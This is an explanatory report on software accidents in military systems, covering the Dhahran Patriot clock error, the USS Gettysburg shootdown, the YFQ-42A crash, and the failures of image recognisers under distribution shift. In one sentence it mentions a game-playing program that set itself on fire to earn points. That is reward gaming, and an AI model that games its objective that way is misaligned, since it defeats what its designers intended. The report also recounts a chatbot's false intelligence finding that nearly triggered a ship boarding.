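# Catastrophic accidents from software failure in military AI: how they happen and what testing can show

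## What a software accident is and how a military system makes it large

Armed forces have used software to watch for attacks, track targets and aim weapons since the Cold War. Patriot, an American land-based missile battery, and Aegis, the combat system aboard US Navy cruisers and destroyers, use radar data to identify objects in the sky and help a crew decide what to shoot. Newer systems use machine learning to recognise objects in images, or language models to summarise intelligence and help pick targets. "Military AI" usually means these newer systems, but a study of accidents should also include the older automation because most of the known accidents involved it.

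Military AI systems can kill the wrong people, or fail to protect the right ones, even when nobody has attacked or misused them. The cause may be a programmer's mistake, a component receiving data unlike the data it was trained on, or bad information passed between two parts that each work on their own. Engineers, testers and commanders need to know how far they can rule out such accidents before a system enters service. The answer depends first on what counts as an accident and what makes one large.

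### Accident, attack and misuse

An accident is unintended harm that no one, including an adversary, set out to cause in that way. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief on how machine learning fails, similarly distinguishes accidents from deliberate misuse, such as an attack with a swarm of drones.

The words "by that route" matter in war because somebody nearly always intends harm. In December 2024 Houthi forces in Yemen fired drones and missiles at an American carrier group in the Red Sea, and during the attack the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. The loss of the jet was an accident because, although the Houthis wanted to hurt the carrier group, they did nothing to make a US cruiser fire on its own side.

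In one of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, insurgents steal the code of a targeting program and paint graphics on school buses so that the program will classify them as enemy vehicles. Analysts then order strikes on the buses. This is an attack rather than an accident because the insurgents deliberately exploit a weakness in image recognition. In another scenario, the same weakness causes an accident when driverless taxis brake for a singer's face on a bus advertisement and thousands of cars collide.

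### Narrow and broad software failure

Suppose an air base has an automatic gun whose specification is to fire at anything that approaches faster than 200 metres per second and sends no friendly reply. A helicopter with a dead transponder approaches at 70 metres per second. The radar reports speed in feet per second, but a programmer forgot to convert the units, so the gun's computer treats the speed as 230 metres per second and opens fire. This is a software failure in the narrow sense, because the code departed from its specification. Now suppose the programmer converted the units correctly, and the gun shoots down a friendly jet that approaches at 250 metres per second with a dead transponder. The code met its specification but still contributed to the deaths, so this is a software failure in the broad sense.

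*Machine Failing*, a study of how the US military acquires software, uses the USS McCain to show that real disputes over blame depend on this difference. The destroyer collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, and 10 sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew and noted that the software had performed flawlessly, which defends the software only in the narrow sense. But the Navy's review of the crash also criticised designers who add automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. Testers who check a program against its requirements can catch the missing unit conversion in the gun, but they will pass the gun that shoots the jet.

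### Rules, training and agents

The versions of Patriot and Aegis involved in the recorded accidents are largely rule-based automation. Programmers wrote the conditions and the responses, so an engineer can in principle read the code and find out why the system treated an aircraft as a threat.

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. To make one recognise a fuel tank from above, developers supply many labelled pictures instead of writing a rule for what it looks like. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Arnold and Toner sort the failures of such components into three groups. Failures of robustness come from unusual inputs, especially distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. In failures of specification, the objective set for the program differs subtly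 from what its designers wanted; in one laboratory case, a boat in a video game learned to set itself on fire because that earned points. In failures of assurance, operators cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

The distinction between narrow and broad failure is harder to apply to machine learning. A requirement may call for 95 percent accuracy on enemy vehicles, and a component may meet it on the test images and still misclassify every school bus. That error does not depart from the written specification, which is one reason the broad sense of failure suits machine learning better.

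An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. A chatbot that answers a single question is a learned component, but it becomes an agent when it can run searches, write files or issue commands, and each step depends on the results of the last. An early error can then affect every later step. One military system may combine all three kinds of software, with an agent drafting a target list from an image classifier's output and a rule-based program guiding the missile.

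### One engagement, from radar to missile

Air defence illustrates well where errors enter, because its steps follow a fixed order and problems arose at most of them in the Gettysburg case. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, the crew of the first jet ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

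The chain starts with a sensor. A radar can miss a real object or report one that isn't there. Gettysburg had reduced the coverage of its main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting, while a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. A miss can do as much harm as a false detection. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone reached an American command post in Kuwait undetected and killed six soldiers, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. That was an enemy attack, and CBS News does not attribute the miss to software.

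Software next joins successive detections into a track, the record of one object with its position, speed and identity. It can merge two aircraft into one track, split one aircraft into two tracks, or keep showing an old position as current. Ships and aircraft also exchange tracks by radio, so a ship can receive a mistaken track from another or lose a friendly aircraft's report of its own position. Link 16, which Gettysburg used for this exchange, had worked poorly for weeks and dropped out many times in the days and hours before the engagement.

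Identification comes third. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries an aircraft's transponder, and a valid reply marks a friend. A missing reply is much weaker evidence, since the aircraft may be hostile or the equipment on either side may be broken. On Gettysburg the IFF failed intermittently. It displayed stale returns and did not match replies to the shared radar picture, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The ship identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

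A program or an officer then ranks the threats by identity, course and speed, and recommends a weapon. This step can add its own errors, such as a threshold so loose that harmless aircraft qualify. It can also work perfectly and still produce the wrong target if the identity it was given is wrong. A jet misidentified as a missile and flying towards a carrier should rank near the top of any sensible list.

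In the last step, a person decides to fire or, in an automatic mode, the machine fires on its own. Gettysburg's captain made the decision himself. Investigators concluded that it was wrong given all the information available to him, that he had "low situational awareness", and that his team could not help him regain it. Calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard.

Accounts differ on whether this was a software accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the loss to too little integrated training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, and does not mention software. But Navy officers told TWZ and other outlets that the IFF fault was a software problem present "across the board", not only on cruisers, and that the Navy had invested over $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies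 in Aegis. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) summarises the 152-page investigation as a story of both rushed training and failed equipment, which fits the evidence best. Faulty software deprived the crew of information that would have identified the jets, and the crew, which had little recent practice alongside the carrier, did not compensate.

### What turns a local error into a catastrophe

The size of a mistake in the computer or the control room is a poor guide to the size of the loss. Nobody died in the Gettysburg incident, but the same kind of error, mistaking an aircraft for an attacker, led the cruiser USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

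Software accidents can be ranked roughly by how many people they kill. The smallest kill a crew or a unit, from the two aviators in a jet to the 28 soldiers who died at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia when a Patriot battery with a timing error failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile. (The failed interception counts as an accident, even though the Scud was an attack, because no one in Iraq had set out to exploit the Patriot's clock.) The next step is the loss of an airliner, which kills a few hundred people. The third is the destruction of a city, which kills hundreds of thousands or more and in practice involves a nuclear weapon. The last is a war, which has no obvious upper limit. No known software accident has reached the last two steps, though false alarms during the Cold War came uncomfortably close.

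How much harm one wrong shot does depends on the weapon. An anti-aircraft missile destroys one aircraft. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles killed 123 children when they hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, according to a count from Bloomberg cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

Running identical copies of a program on many ships makes it more likely that they all fail at once, even if the average number of failures stays the same. In a fleet of 30 ships, each might have a program that fails in one combat situation out of a hundred. If the faults occur independently, a situation that involves all 30 ships produces 0.3 failures on average, and the chance that every ship fails together is 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. If all 30 run the same code and meet the same triggering condition, the average is still 0.3, but one time in a hundred the whole fleet loses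 its defences at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Real fleets lie somewhere between the two cases, because ships differ in equipment and rarely meet identical conditions. But the Navy's IFF fault was a shared one, and more than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the same series of combat operations.

In a tightly coupled system, the parts connect so directly that an error spreads before anyone can intervene. Arnold and Toner imagine an engineer who accidentally puts simulated data into a public electricity feed and corrects it within seconds, but by then a utility's software has shut down several power plants. Military planning is moving in that direction. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, made by Palantir, condenses hours or days of work into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.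 American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so 86 seconds is not the time anyone spent on a target, but at that rate many more strikes can follow a mistaken one before anyone learns of it.

The fourth factor is an opponent who may mistake the accident for an attack. In Arnold and Toner's starkest scenario, an American missile-defence system misidentifies an unusual glare over the Bering Strait as a series of launches and fires interceptors at nothing. The interceptors hurt no one, but Chinese radar detects them. Chinese commanders believe that they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike, which causes all the deaths in the scenario.

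A milder but real incident seems to have happened in the spring of 2026. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays a CNN report that an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and produced the false finding that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into standard format, and commanders treated it as ordinary intelligence. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely and called off the operation. One unnamed source told CNN that the analyst's report "almost started a war", though a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic crisis. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did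 not respond to its request for comment.

### The public record

Most of the large losses and serious near misses on record involve older automation. Besides Dhahran, the Vincennes and the McCain, *Machine Failing* discusses the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and a 1979 false alert in American missile-warning computers. Scholars have had years to study these cases, and the causes of several are well understood.

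The record for machine learning, as of October 2026, is short and much less clear. The Chinese ship is a near miss known only through anonymous sources. Minab is the gravest case, and its cause is in dispute. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a military site. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. No public evidence establishes that a learned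 component chose the school. The best-supported account is that a hurried process failed to catch an old database error before launch, which makes Minab at most a software failure in the broad sense. Calling the strike an accident does not settle the legal question, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime.

Two other recent cases do not count as software accidents. In July 2026 a Russian drone that selected its own target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. Its operators had sent it to attack a gas station, so this was an attack using a learned component rather than an accident. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets, whose six crew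 members all survived. US Central Command's first statement, given in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, left the cause open. The Wall Street Journal's sources later attributed the shootdown to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot who misidentified the jets, according to a Romanian report, Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*. No one has publicly traced the error to software.

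Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from these accidents. The Pentagon has not published its Minab investigation. Unlike the loss of an airliner, a false intelligence report that somebody catches in time can usually stay hidden. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that comparable errors had happened before, according to CNN's sources. Nobody outside the armed forces can count how many targets Maven has processed or how many chatbot answers have gone into intelligence reports, so a short list of known accidents is not evidence of a low failure rate.

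## Errors in code and requirements

The simplest software accidents come from arithmetic errors or wrong assumptions about how people will use a system, and they can happen without machine learning. In 1991, a Patriot battery with rule-based software failed to engage a Scud missile at Dhahran because its clock had drifted by a third of a second. In 2026, an uncrewed American jet crashed in California because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and balance. No public evidence suggests that the autopilot had a learned component.

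### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Alpha Battery, one of six Patriot batteries guarding the airfields and seaports around Dhahran, was assigned to protect the air base but did not fire at the missile. The main public account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to a House subcommittee by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO investigators interviewed the officials who maintained the software, studied the code and confirmed the Army's finding that the fault lay in how the battery's computer handled time.

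A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. It then processes only the radar returns from an area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms that it is a Scud and continues to track it. Otherwise it discards the detection as a false alarm.

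This prediction needs an accurate time. Patriot's clock kept an exact count, as a whole number, of the tenths of a second since the last restart. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. But the binary digits of one tenth, 0.000110011001100..., never end, just as the decimal digits of one third never end. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits, so it dropped the remaining digits. The stored number was too small by about 0.000000095, so the calculated time fell behind by that many seconds with each tick of the clock.

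Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours. Its clock ticked ten times a second, and each tick added an error of 0.000000095 seconds. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error grew to about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated that this error moved the range gate 687 metres away from the Scud.

That distance does not quite match GAO's speed for the missile. GAO says the Scud flew at 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At that speed, a timing error of 0.3433 seconds, GAO's more exact figure, would move the gate only 576 metres. A shift of 687 metres implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO does not explain the difference.

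| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift according to GAO (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 | 250% |

The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, because the last column follows from Israeli data whatever the Scud's exact speed. Israeli crews had found a shift of 20 percent of the gate after 8 hours, and the shift grows in proportion to running time. Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. At 100 hours the shift was 250 percent, five times that limit. The figures for Dhahran are calculated rather than measured, because Alpha Battery kept no technical record of the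 engagement.

The crew had no chance to catch the error themselves. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Sağlam, 2016), a student paper that draws on congressional hearings and the trade press, Alpha Battery's operators were expecting the Scud because a unit further forward had tracked it as it passed. Their own screens showed no sign of it.

The clock error explains why Alpha Battery did not fire, but nobody can say whether the soldiers would have lived if it had. Even a working range gate would not have guaranteed an interception, since critics doubted after the war that Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

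### Why the rounding errors did not cancel

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out that GAO's explanation is incomplete. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If the clock is 0.34 seconds slow at both pulses, the error should disappear when the computer subtracts one time from the other.

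If two pulses are exactly one second apart after 100 hours of running, their true times are 360,000 and 360,001 seconds. With the shortened value of one tenth, the computer calculates 359,999.6567 seconds for the first pulse and almost exactly one second more for the next. The interval between them is wrong by about a millionth of a second, and a Scud travels 2 millimetres in that time. A Patriot with a consistently slow clock could therefore have run for weeks and still looked in the right place.

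Skeel learned that the clock was not consistently slow. Programmers had written the original software some 20 years earlier in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's instructions. When the Army sent Patriots to the Gulf, programmers modified the software several times to handle fast ballistic missiles. One change added a subroutine, a reusable piece of code, that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers inserted it in only some of them.

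The computer could therefore subtract an old, inaccurate time from a new, accurate one. In the example, 360,001 minus 359,999.6567 is 1.3433 seconds instead of 1. The computer would then look for the Scud a third of a second too far along its path. On this account, a partial correction to the clock caused the error, and the program would have tracked the missile better without it.

Skeel is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the frequent repetition of his explanation suggests. He did not name his informant, and GAO does not mention a missing call to the subroutine. Sağlam's identical explanation comes from Skeel, so it is not independent support. The best evidence is indirect: the Israelis observed a shift that was already large after 8 hours, which could not have happened if the errors had cancelled. Something in the program must have mixed two versions of the time, and a half-finished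 correction is the only specific published explanation.

### The assumption about running time

Patriot's designers built the system for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. A battery would operate in one place for only a few hours and then move to avoid detection. Under those conditions the rounding error hardly matters, even if it does not cancel out. After four hours the clock is 0.014 seconds slow, and in 0.014 seconds an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles per hour travels about 9 metres.

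In Saudi Arabia and Israel, batteries stayed in fixed positions to defend bases and cities, and their crews left them running, which let the clock error grow. Their targets also flew two and a half times as fast as those the system was designed for. Both changes increased the shift, which equals the clock error multiplied by the target's speed.

This makes Dhahran hard to classify as a software failure in the narrow sense. A clock that is accurate enough for a few hours meets a requirement to run for a few hours, and the mistake is then to keep relying on that requirement after the mission has changed. The missing subroutine call, if Skeel is right about it, was a plain coding error. But even that error would have stayed tolerable if crews had restarted their computers as often as the Army assumed.

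Officials could have corrected the assumption on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy and changed the software to compensate, but they did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. They could have calculated that if the gate shifts by 20 percent in 8 hours, it shifts by 50 percent in 20.

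The Project Office released the corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming, but it did not specify how many hours counted as very long. Officials later told GAO that they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

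Alpha Battery had been running for 100 hours when the attack came, so its last restart was on about 21 February, the day of the message. It would have passed the 20-hour limit on about 22 February. For the next three days the battery probably could not track any Scud, and its crew had not been given a time limit from which they could have known this.

Sağlam writes that the cassettes carrying the new software left an American air base on 23 February without the highest delivery priority and reached Riyadh the next day. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the Scud hit. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

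The crew could have stayed safe without the cassettes by restarting its computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. As soon as it had confirmed the Israeli finding, the Army could have told every crew to restart its computer every few hours, which would have kept the shift small.

### The loss of a YFQ-42A

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. One of them, the YFQ-42A, built by General Atomics, first flew in August 2025. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed just after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, reported no injuries and announced a pause in flight tests.

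General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), published on 21 May, attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and unnamed "technical authorities" endorsed the change after a joint review with the Air Force. Flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026), 44 days after the crash.

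An autopilot uses both figures to calculate how hard to move the control surfaces. A heavier aircraft needs more lift to climb. The centre of gravity, the point around which the aircraft balances, affects how readily the nose rises and falls. If a jet's fuel sits further back than its autopilot calculates, the autopilot will move the tail surfaces as if the nose were heavy, and the nose will rise too far. If the wings then lose lift just after takeoff, the jet has almost no time to recover, though it may have enough at 10,000 metres. This is only one way such an error could bring down an aircraft. General Atomics has not explained publicly whether its autopilot put the balance point too far back or too far forward, or whether the mistake came from a formula, a sensor or a figure someone entered.

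The faulty software was the autopilot, which most people would not call AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) separates the autopilot, which handles the basics of flying, from the mission software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing. The mission software, or "AI pilot", turns a human operator's broad directions into manoeuvres and passes them to the autopilot. Even an excellent AI pilot would therefore depend on the autopilot having the correct weight for the aircraft.

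Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft business, said the fault came from a high-performance autopilot designed for this prototype. Because the autopilot was new, the company's experience with other drones, which it puts at more than 9 million flight hours, was weak evidence about this software.

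Everything the public knows about the cause comes from the manufacturer, General Atomics. The Air Force took part in the review, and its statements are consistent with the company's explanation but add no technical detail. General Atomics was competing for a production contract at the time, and the Air Force was asking for nearly $1 billion to buy its first aircraft of this kind. These interests are no reason to disbelieve the company, which admitted to a fault in its own product, but they make it more important to see the evidence behind its one-sentence diagnosis, especially since a simple software error is easier to fix than a flaw in the airframe.

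Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. The crash supports his view, because it destroyed one aircraft and killed no one, while the same fault in wartime might have brought down several jets at once. But finding one fault gives little evidence about those that remain. The approach works only for defects that appear under test conditions, and any number of short tests would have missed Patriot's clock error.

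The aircraft has since carried weapons. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reported that the shot took place in November at the Navy's China Lake range. Earlier in the year, the team had flown the aircraft with inert missiles to check its handling, its data link with the weapon and its response to an operator's commands.

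A missile launch is somewhat relevant to the April fault because releasing a missile immediately changes the aircraft's weight and balance. The test suggests that the corrected autopilot can handle at least one such change. However, it was a single launch from one known loading, and a test against a digital target cannot show whether the missile would have hit a real aircraft.

### How ordinary defects survive testing

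Both defects were easy to recognize once engineers knew where to look, but they got through because testers had not created the conditions that exposed them. If the Army had tested a Patriot battery in a thousand four-hour runs, it would have collected 4,000 hours of data without missing a Scud because of the clock error, since the range gate never shifts by more than 10 percent in four hours. A single 21-hour run would have revealed the fault. Total test hours therefore don't show whether a system is free of errors that grow within each run. The Army learned this from the accident, and by September 1991 it had carried out an endurance test to look for other problems that appear only after long operation.

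With an aircraft, the untested condition is more likely to be a configuration. A jet with two missile positions, each loaded or empty, and ten possible fuel levels at take-off has 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 loadings. Trying each one with five versions of the software would take 200 test flights. No programme will fly them all, so engineers test a sample and calculate the rest. The YFQ-42A flew for more than seven months before the crash, so either the combination of weight and balance that caused it was unusual, or the fault arrived with a recent change to the software or the aircraft.

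More testing does not help much when testers share the designers' wrong assumption. Testers take their conditions from the requirements. If the requirements describe a battery that moves every few hours, a test plan based on them will contain short runs, and the battery will pass. Even a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification would rely on the same assumption.

Information from users can break this circle. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Their caution was understandable during a missile campaign, but it meant that the Army learned about the clock problem from Israeli commanders, who did use recorders. Even without recorders, the Project Office could have made the simplest check, which was to ask each battery how long its computer had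 been running.

Even after a defect is discovered, it remains dangerous until the correction reaches every user. The corrected software reached Dhahran ten days after its release, and the Scud struck on the ninth day. General Atomics could ground its jets while engineers looked for the fault, but a battery defending a base cannot stop operating for six weeks. Just installing the correction on a Patriot meant shutting it down for one or two hours.

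Delivering fixes faster also carries risk. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and Sağlam cites testimony that the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, assessed and incorporated one change for intercepting Scuds in less than a week in 1990. If Skeel's informant was right, one of these hurried modifications created the mismatch between the two clocks. An army that sends out corrections quickly therefore has to test each one as new software, under the conditions its crews face. Until it has done so, it can protect crews with a temporary operating limit, as long as the limit is given as a specific number.

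## Target recognition that fails outside its training conditions

Once engineers suspected Patriot's clock, they could find the error by reading the code. A learned image recogniser can do well on every test image and then misidentify most objects after a change in the weather or the camera angle, even though its code runs exactly as its programmers intended. Because there is no faulty line to find, such errors are usually software failures only in the broad sense.

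### How a recogniser is trained and tested

Suppose developers want a program that finds missile launchers in aerial photographs. They collect images, and people label each one "launcher" or "no launcher". The program receives an image as a grid of numbers giving each pixel's brightness. It multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers, using millions of adjustable values called weights, and produces a score for each label. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. A training algorithm compares the scores with the correct label, calculates which small change to each weight would have brought the scores closer to it, and makes that change. It repeats this process over the whole collection many times.

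Training a single algorithm might require 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a book about Project Maven. This Pentagon programme began by applying machine learning to surveillance images and grew into the Maven targeting software.

Before training, developers set aside some of the labelled images to test whether the program has learned patterns that apply to new images or has only memorised its examples. But these held-out images usually come from the same collection as the training images, with the same cameras, places and seasons, so a high score shows only that the program can handle new images taken under those conditions.

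Average accuracy can also hide a severe weakness. For example, a set of 10,000 held-out images might include 9,900 that show clear weather and 100 that show snow. A program that gets 2 percent of the clear images and 70 percent of the snowy ones wrong makes 198 + 70 = 268 errors. Its overall accuracy is 97.3 percent, so it would probably pass. If an army then uses it where nine in ten images show snow, it will get about 63 percent of all images wrong.

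### Distribution shift

In the standard notation, x is an image, y is its correct label, and P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that image with that label. Distribution shift means that

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

A held-out test estimates the error rate on data like the training data, but a crew needs to know the error rate in the conditions where they will use the system. Testing more images from the original collection makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it any closer to the error rate in use.

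Snow, fog or a new camera changes the images a target recognition program receives. Moving the program from a training range full of launchers to a province with only three changes how often "launcher" is the correct label. The correct label for the same image can also change. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72 tank, so a program trained to mark every T-72 as hostile would also mark friendly ones, however well it recognised the tank.

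Some shifts from training conditions are easy to foresee. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that is inaccurate in freezing weather because its training data included no such weather. Other shifts build up slowly, as dirt collects on a sensor or the landscape in satellite images changes. An update to a sensor's software can also cause a shift. The National Academies add that such models cannot reliably detect when an image is unlike their training data. An operator may therefore get no warning that the model is operating outside its training conditions.

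A single successful field trial shows only how a target recogniser performs in the conditions on the day. The Pentagon rates new technology on a readiness scale from 1 to 9, where level 7 means a prototype has been demonstrated in its operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025) rightly argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a model could reach level 7 and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. They give the examples of a recogniser that works in clear weather but not in fog and another trained on desert that struggles in jungle, though these are illustrations, not measured results.

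Decoys and camouflage also produce images unlike the training data, though an error that an enemy causes with them counts as an attack.

### Learning the background

A recogniser can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. Suppose every photograph of a launcher comes from a desert range and every photograph without one comes from farmland. The rule "sand means launcher" would be correct every time. Recognising either the launcher's shape or the sand would remove the training errors, so the program may learn to rely on the sand. It could still score 100 percent on the held-out images, because they contain the same coincidence. In the field it would flag lorries parked on sand and miss launchers parked on grass.

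Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a flawed program to tell wolves from huskies for *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They used 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The program learned to label an animal a wolf when there was snow in the picture. Because the experiment was small and designed to produce this error, it shows that the error can happen but not how often it does.

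Engineers can look for a background cue by covering parts of an image and checking whether the score changes, or by testing the system on images of launchers on grass and of empty patches of sand. These checks work well for cues that somebody suspects. Engineers are much more likely to overlook a cue such as a shadow that always falls the same way because one aircraft took all the photographs at noon.

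### High confidence and low accuracy

The best-known military example comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his account of a test of an experimental target recogniser. The program first processed data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above, then data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down for several missiles. On the second set, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90 percent.

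Simpson found the program's confidence more worrying than its accuracy. An operator who knows that a program is right a quarter of the time will check its answers or switch it off. But if the operator relies on a rule that discards every detection below 80 percent confidence, the rule will not remove errors made with 90 percent confidence.

A recogniser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

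P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c, for every value of c

A program is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90 percent of the objects it labels with 90 percent confidence are labelled correctly. To measure a program's calibration error, engineers group its answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If Simpson's program stated 90 percent confidence for every answer, its calibration error was 65 percentage points, because only 25 percent of its answers were correct.

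Such gaps arise partly from the way many recognisers calculate confidence. The program gives each label a score, and the last step usually turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100, by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If "launcher" scores 4 and "lorry" scores 1, the results are 54.6 and 2.7, and the stated confidence in "launcher" is 54.6 / 57.3, or 95 percent. This figure depends only on the difference between the scores. An object unlike anything in the training data still gets a score for each label, and the difference may be large. Unless developers add a separate check, the program cannot output "neither".

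Simpson's test is good evidence that a large gap can occur, but it does not show the cause, because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Defense One does not report the number of images, and the accuracy figure was a rough one that Simpson gave aloud. A 2026 article in Air Force Times describes the result as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original account describes only a test with data from a second sensor.

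Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and he did not think the Air Force should give up on automatic target recognition. More varied data would probably have helped, but it is hard for armed forces to get. A company developing driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from every side in all weather, but an air force may have plenty of overhead imagery and very few pictures of a Chinese or Russian missile from any other angle. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic data, which are artificial images generated from real ones. These can add missing angles, but if the artificial snow or shadows look different from real ones, the training data will still differ from the conditions of use.

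### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate recogniser will produce mostly false alerts if real targets are rare. Suppose a recogniser detects 99 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, and one object in every 1,000 is a launcher. Among 100,000 objects there are 100 launchers, and the recogniser finds 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900 objects. Only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or about 9 percent, are correct.

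In general, if b is the share of objects that are real targets (the base rate), d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are correct = d·b / (d·b + a·(1 − b))

The table applies this formula to 100,000 objects and keeps the detection rate at 99 percent.

| Real targets per 1,000 objects | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
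|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 10 | 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |

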